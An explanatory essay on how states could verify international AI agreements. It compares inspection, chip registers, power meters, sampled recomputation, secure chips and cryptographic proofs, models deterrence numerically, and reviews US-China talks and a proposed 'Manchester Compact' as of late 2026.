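*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorted ten methods by how much they require of the inspected state. Some need little or no access, some need the state's permission, and some need rules about the chips themselves. The next table compares the main methods now under discussion.

| Method | What it observes | What stays secret | Whom the states must trust | Readiness in late 2026 |
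|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and inspectors | Buildings, power supply, whether a site is running | From above, all the work inside; on site, whatever the access rules protect | Their own satellites, and the inspectors' discretion | Usable now |
| Chip registers | How many chips there are, and where | What the chips do | The records of makers and owners, with spot checks | States could start now |
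| Power meters | The rough type of work | Models, data and code | A simple meter that both sides can examine | Early tests |
| Network taps and recomputed samples | Whether declared work really took place | Everything outside the sample, and most of what is in it | The isolated room where the rechecks happen | Prototypes |
| Secure chips | Which code and model a chip is running | The model and the data | The chip's maker | On sale, but impractical for the largest models |
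| Cryptographic proofs | Whether a computation matched its description | Everything else | The mathematics and the software | Too slow for large models |

If two governments agreed to stop AI training tomorrow, they would have to rely mostly on the methods in the first two rows of the table. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that such a treaty would mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stay shut. It is much easier to see that a data centre is using no power than to find out what a running one is computing. But a shutdown also stops all the permitted work. The other methods matter because they could allow data centres to reopen for that work.

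Power meters would reveal the least. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* mentions early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish training from other computing. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes such readings as noisy and coarse, but presents this as an advantage when states worry about leaks. A meter outside the computers also doesn't rely on what they report, which is useful when the party suspected of cheating owns the data center.

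Interviews with staff can also supply evidence. Harack and colleagues think that states could set these up comparatively quickly, but that people are too unreliable, and too hard to make secure, for an agreement to depend on them alone.

### How does recomputing a sample work?

The most developed plan for two states that distrust each other is probably *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Devices on the network cables record what goes in and out of the AI servers. The inspected state then commits to these records by handing over a short string of characters calculated from them. The string doesn't reveal the records, but it would no longer match them if the state later changed one. The verifier chooses some records at random, and computers with no outside connection repeat the recorded work and compare the results.

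A tiny sample can be enough. Suppose a data centre has a million records and one in a hundred is false. If the verifier rechecks 300 of them at random, and rechecking a false record always exposes it, the verifier has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

Honest records also sometimes fail to match, because computers can get slightly different totals when they add the same numbers in a different order. Suppose this happens to one honest record in a thousand. An honest state then has a 26% chance of at least one mismatch among its 300 rechecks. In the fishing game's terms, the false-alarm probability e is 0.26 and the detection probability d is 0.96. With a temptation α of 2, the states would need a δ of at least 0.69, and they would lose over a third of the value of cooperation to false alarms.

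Requiring a second mismatch before reporting anything helps a great deal. It reduces e to 0.04 and d to 0.84, so the lowest workable δ falls to 0.57 and the states keep 95% of the value. Making the recomputation more exact would be even better. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with inexact results.

### Can chips and proofs replace the inspector?

Some chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which keeps the chip's work encrypted and issues a signed statement of which program and model the chip has loaded. This would work well if both states trusted whoever made the chip and looked after its secret keys, but neither China nor the United States has much reason to trust the other's companies with that. According to the FAR.AI summary, these features also give limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to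 the chip, and they usually can't yet handle the largest models.

Harack and colleagues think it would take several years for chips with new features designed for a treaty to make up a meaningful part of all AI compute. Nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip without destroying it, so each side might also suspect that the new features enable spying. Separate devices, such as monitored network equipment, look easier because they can use older, simpler chips that both sides can check or make together. They might be ready after as little as several months of focused work.

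A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip maker. It shows mathematically that a statement is true, for example that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing anything else. But producing one takes more than 1,000 times the work of running the model, according to *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen's announcement of a workshop talk. The talk presented a method ten times better than the previous best, tested on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

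If the improvement meant that proving a computation took about 100 times as much computing as running it, a state still could not prove everything it computed. But proving 300 records out of a million would add only 3% to its total computing, compared with 30% before the improvement. The method might not work as well on models thousands of times larger, and the low-trust plan keeps these proofs in reserve until they are good enough to replace recomputation.

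Harack and colleagues combine several of these methods. A state's own data centre commits to its records, using either secure chips or network equipment. The states also build a neutral data centre together, which neither can look inside. The inspected state sends its real data there. The neutral data centre checks the data against the commitments, runs tests that the other state may keep secret, and releases only the result. Lawfare describes the general principle that one side can be certain the right program ran on the right data without seeing the data.

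In 2025 they concluded that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they expected only limited verification even then. They assume political will as well as engineering, and most of those five years of effort still seems to lie ahead, since David's survey found that the tools were not ready to deploy in December 2026.

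### What exactly would the states be checking?

Twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* on 24 November 2026 (Shih, Song et al., 2026). They start from the need to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and regard the three approaches as complementary. Inspectors and auditors would presumably belong to the first, cryptographic evidence to the second, and meters or chips built into data centres to the third. The researchers say the mechanisms vary in maturity and still need testing with governments and industry, and they discuss how the US and China could do research on them that both would trust.

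It is still unclear which claims are most important to verify. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, lists candidates such as "this model has passed certain tests" and "this training run follows the agreed code and data". Some tools can check several claims but others can check only one, so Amodo is asking governments and developers which tools to build first.

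A verifier could check only that computers are running approved models and not training new ones. It would need to recognise a short list of permitted models and treat everything else as suspect. This is probably simpler than checking a training run, but it requires a complete halt to training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on this approach alone. Verifying that training stays within limits is arguably harder, but would allow some training to continue.

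### What are verified compute allocation disclosures?

A proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, would let companies go on training but show how much of their compute they spend on it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan to slow AI down needs something like this, unless it switches off the chips altogether. A company could otherwise obey any rule on its monitored computers and break it on others. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe four steps:

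1. The company logs every job on its chips. For a research job, the log includes its owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data, and which other jobs or AI agents it started.
2. The company converts all the chip-hours into one unit, and people and AI systems together sort the jobs by purpose. Any work that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety.
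3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random selection of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 2% for customers' work that it also trains on, and 19% for serving customers. If the company slows down, the first two fall to a combined 20%, and serving customers rises to 51%. The chips therefore still earn money, which should make a slowdown easier for investors to accept than a shutdown.

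Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this most likely would not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

The audit is the hard part. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real cap would give companies strong reasons to get around it. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but this is a judgement about a system that nobody has built. Any such estimate assumes that the auditor can meet Lifland's two requirements for verification, which are to confirm that the visible compute is doing what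 the company claims and that there is no other compute. It also assumes that the auditor can reliably distinguish capabilities research from other work. Dean and Larsen worry especially about outside compute and wrongly classified projects, because either can happen without anyone at the company deciding to lie.

If the 6% error means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%, two fifths more than the cap allows. The cap also limits the share of compute, not the amount, so a company that doubles its chips can double its capabilities research and still report 15%.

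The scheme is also harder to apply to states than to companies. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through channels where false statements carry penalties, starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later including financial reports. A chief executive who could face legal liability has reason to check the figures carefully. A government that lies to another government faces no such liability, and it can help its companies lie as well. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* nevertheless recommends moving from a domestic slowdown to an international one as early as feasible.

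### Which weakness breaks the agreement first?

The conditions from earlier sections give a rough answer. Suppose a period is one month, α = 2 and δ = 0.9. As in the earlier example of a race, a state that cheats has a 5% chance each month of winning a permanent lead worth three times as much as cooperation. The agreement can then survive a delay T of up to three months between the violation and the response. In the next table, d and e for recomputed samples come from the calculation above. The other values are guesses meant only to show how the conditions work.

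| What the monitor does | d | e | T in months | Lowest δ for this accuracy | Fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that declared sites are shut | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Recomputes samples at declared sites | 0.84 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.57 | Yes |
| The same, with two months to investigate each alarm | 0.84 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.55 | Just |
| Looks for undeclared sites | 0.50 | 0.02 | 6 | 0.68 | No |

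Detection is accurate enough in all four rows, even for the search that misses half of all hidden sites. The agreement fails because that search takes too long. After six months, a state that cheated would have about a 26% chance of having won, and the agreement holds only if that chance is no more than 4%.

A search that finds hidden sites at unpredictable times does somewhat better. With the same numbers, it deters cheating if it has at least a 22% chance of finding the site each month, an average wait of at most about four and a half months. This calculation leaves out false alarms. It also treats accuracy and delay separately, which slightly overstates how well the monitor works. The search gets harder over time because better algorithms let a cheat do the same work in a smaller building.

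A good chip register is probably the cheapest way to speed up the search. A hidden data centre needs chips, so if a state can't account for a large batch of its own, the search can start with those. I expect an accurate count of chips to help an agreement more in its first years than faster cryptographic proofs would. The count would miss any chips that a state secretly owned before it began.

At declared sites, the danger is that the two sides will mishandle an alarm. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that they must first test the system to learn what its usual false alarms look like, and must also agree on a procedure in which the inspected state discloses more and more until everyone can attribute the alarm to either technical error or malice. In the third row, two months of this procedure cut false alarms from 4% to 1% but use up all the time available. If the two sides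 argue for another month, the threat of a response is no longer a deterrent.

A larger temptation raises the δ needed to sustain the agreement. With α at 7, recomputed samples would need a δ of 0.91, so the agreement would fail even at the declared sites.

### Who could do the verifying?

Daley imagines a technical secretariat that the United States and China govern jointly. It would receive narrowly specified records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access when something looked wrong. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Because an accused state would help run the secretariat, it could hold up a report about itself. The secretariat would be more useful if it had to send its findings to both governments automatically.

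Daley treats a deal between two states as a simplification, since other countries also host chips and cloud services. A new agency with many members could cover those countries, but it would be slow to build. Scientists took two decades to develop the methods for checking the nuclear test ban, and Daley thinks an AI equivalent would have to be ready much sooner.

The Lowy Institute's article argues for using a state with no leading AI companies, in particular Australia, as a verifier. Such a state has no laboratories of its own to protect and could make little use of a rival's secrets. Australia also hosts 21 stations of the network that monitors for nuclear tests, the third most of any country. But the article acknowledges that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust an American ally equally, so it suggests that Australia contribute to a multilateral body instead of acting alone. A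 country less closely tied to either side might at least host the neutral data centre, since a state that wanted to leave the agreement could seize equipment on its own soil.

The parties could also verify each other with their own devices and do without a third party for most purposes, which is the aim of the low-trust plan. According to the working-paper version, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, both sides rely on the room where the rechecks happen. The verifier needs it to produce an accurate answer, and the inspected state needs it to reveal nothing beyond that answer. Security comes from repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical guards, so neither side has to trust the other's digital equipment. The two sides share only simple analogue parts that both can take apart.

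I think this is the most promising starting point because it requires the least trust. People would still have to guard the room and decide whether a mismatch was an accident, and a secretariat or a neutral state would be useful for making those decisions.

### Can a monitor see compliance and nothing else?

Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control showed that inspections can fail because they reveal too much. Daley argues that an inspected state should be able to audit what a monitoring system does with its data. This is part of a wider requirement he calls "filterability", under which the system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else instead of relying on inspectors to ignore what they see. Before anyone relies on the system, experts should measure what it leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its answers with other information. The system should also limit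 how long it keeps any data.

The INF Treaty showed that filters can work. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a detector that used neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. They argue that AI has no comparable measurement that would reveal a dangerous system before it does harm. They are right about capability, which is why so many proposals monitor chips and electricity instead. A filter is at least conceivable for these. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but protecting a whole monitoring system against a powerful state would be much harder.

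His main objection to technical optimism is that better analysis tools also make spying easier. An AI system that can recognise a banned training run from power readings may also be able to work out from the same data when a rival will finish its next model. Better monitoring could therefore make agreement harder, because the inspected state may offer less access. Coarse meters are a partial defence, because nobody can extract detail that the meters never recorded. But they also detect fewer violations, so the parties would have to decide how many they are willing to miss.

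Daley argues that this decision is political, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. During the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was true, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain facts about geology and construction, and opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. Opponents of an AI agreement will argue the same way, since they can always imagine a hidden cluster. Daley suggests that the two sides agree beforehand on which threats to test, have independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty without revealing how to cheat. This would at least force critics to say how likely their scenario is.

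He also warns that a report comes too late if a state has already trained the model and copied it. He therefore wants checks during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and responses that can start with small steps, such as extra inspections, before the parties suspend access to each other's markets.

### How far have governments got?

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have a dialogue about AI and an agreement to warn each other of incidents. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the talks to the May summit in Beijing. China announced them as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore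 alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that month on a proposal that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Xi's view that AI must develop under human control with Donald Trump's repeated dismissal of the idea that it could threaten humanity.

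As of 17 November, the next round of talks had not taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models.

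The channel is therefore a system of self-reporting, in which each government decides what to tell the other. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding and give officials some practice in sharing bad news. But it sets no limits and gives neither side a way to check what the other leaves out. A brief on the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the general point that self-reporting does not replace external verification.

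Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The United States and China are both G20 members, so Britain could propose independent checks to both. Those checks will be of little use until the compact includes a commitment precise enough for someone to report that a country has broken it.
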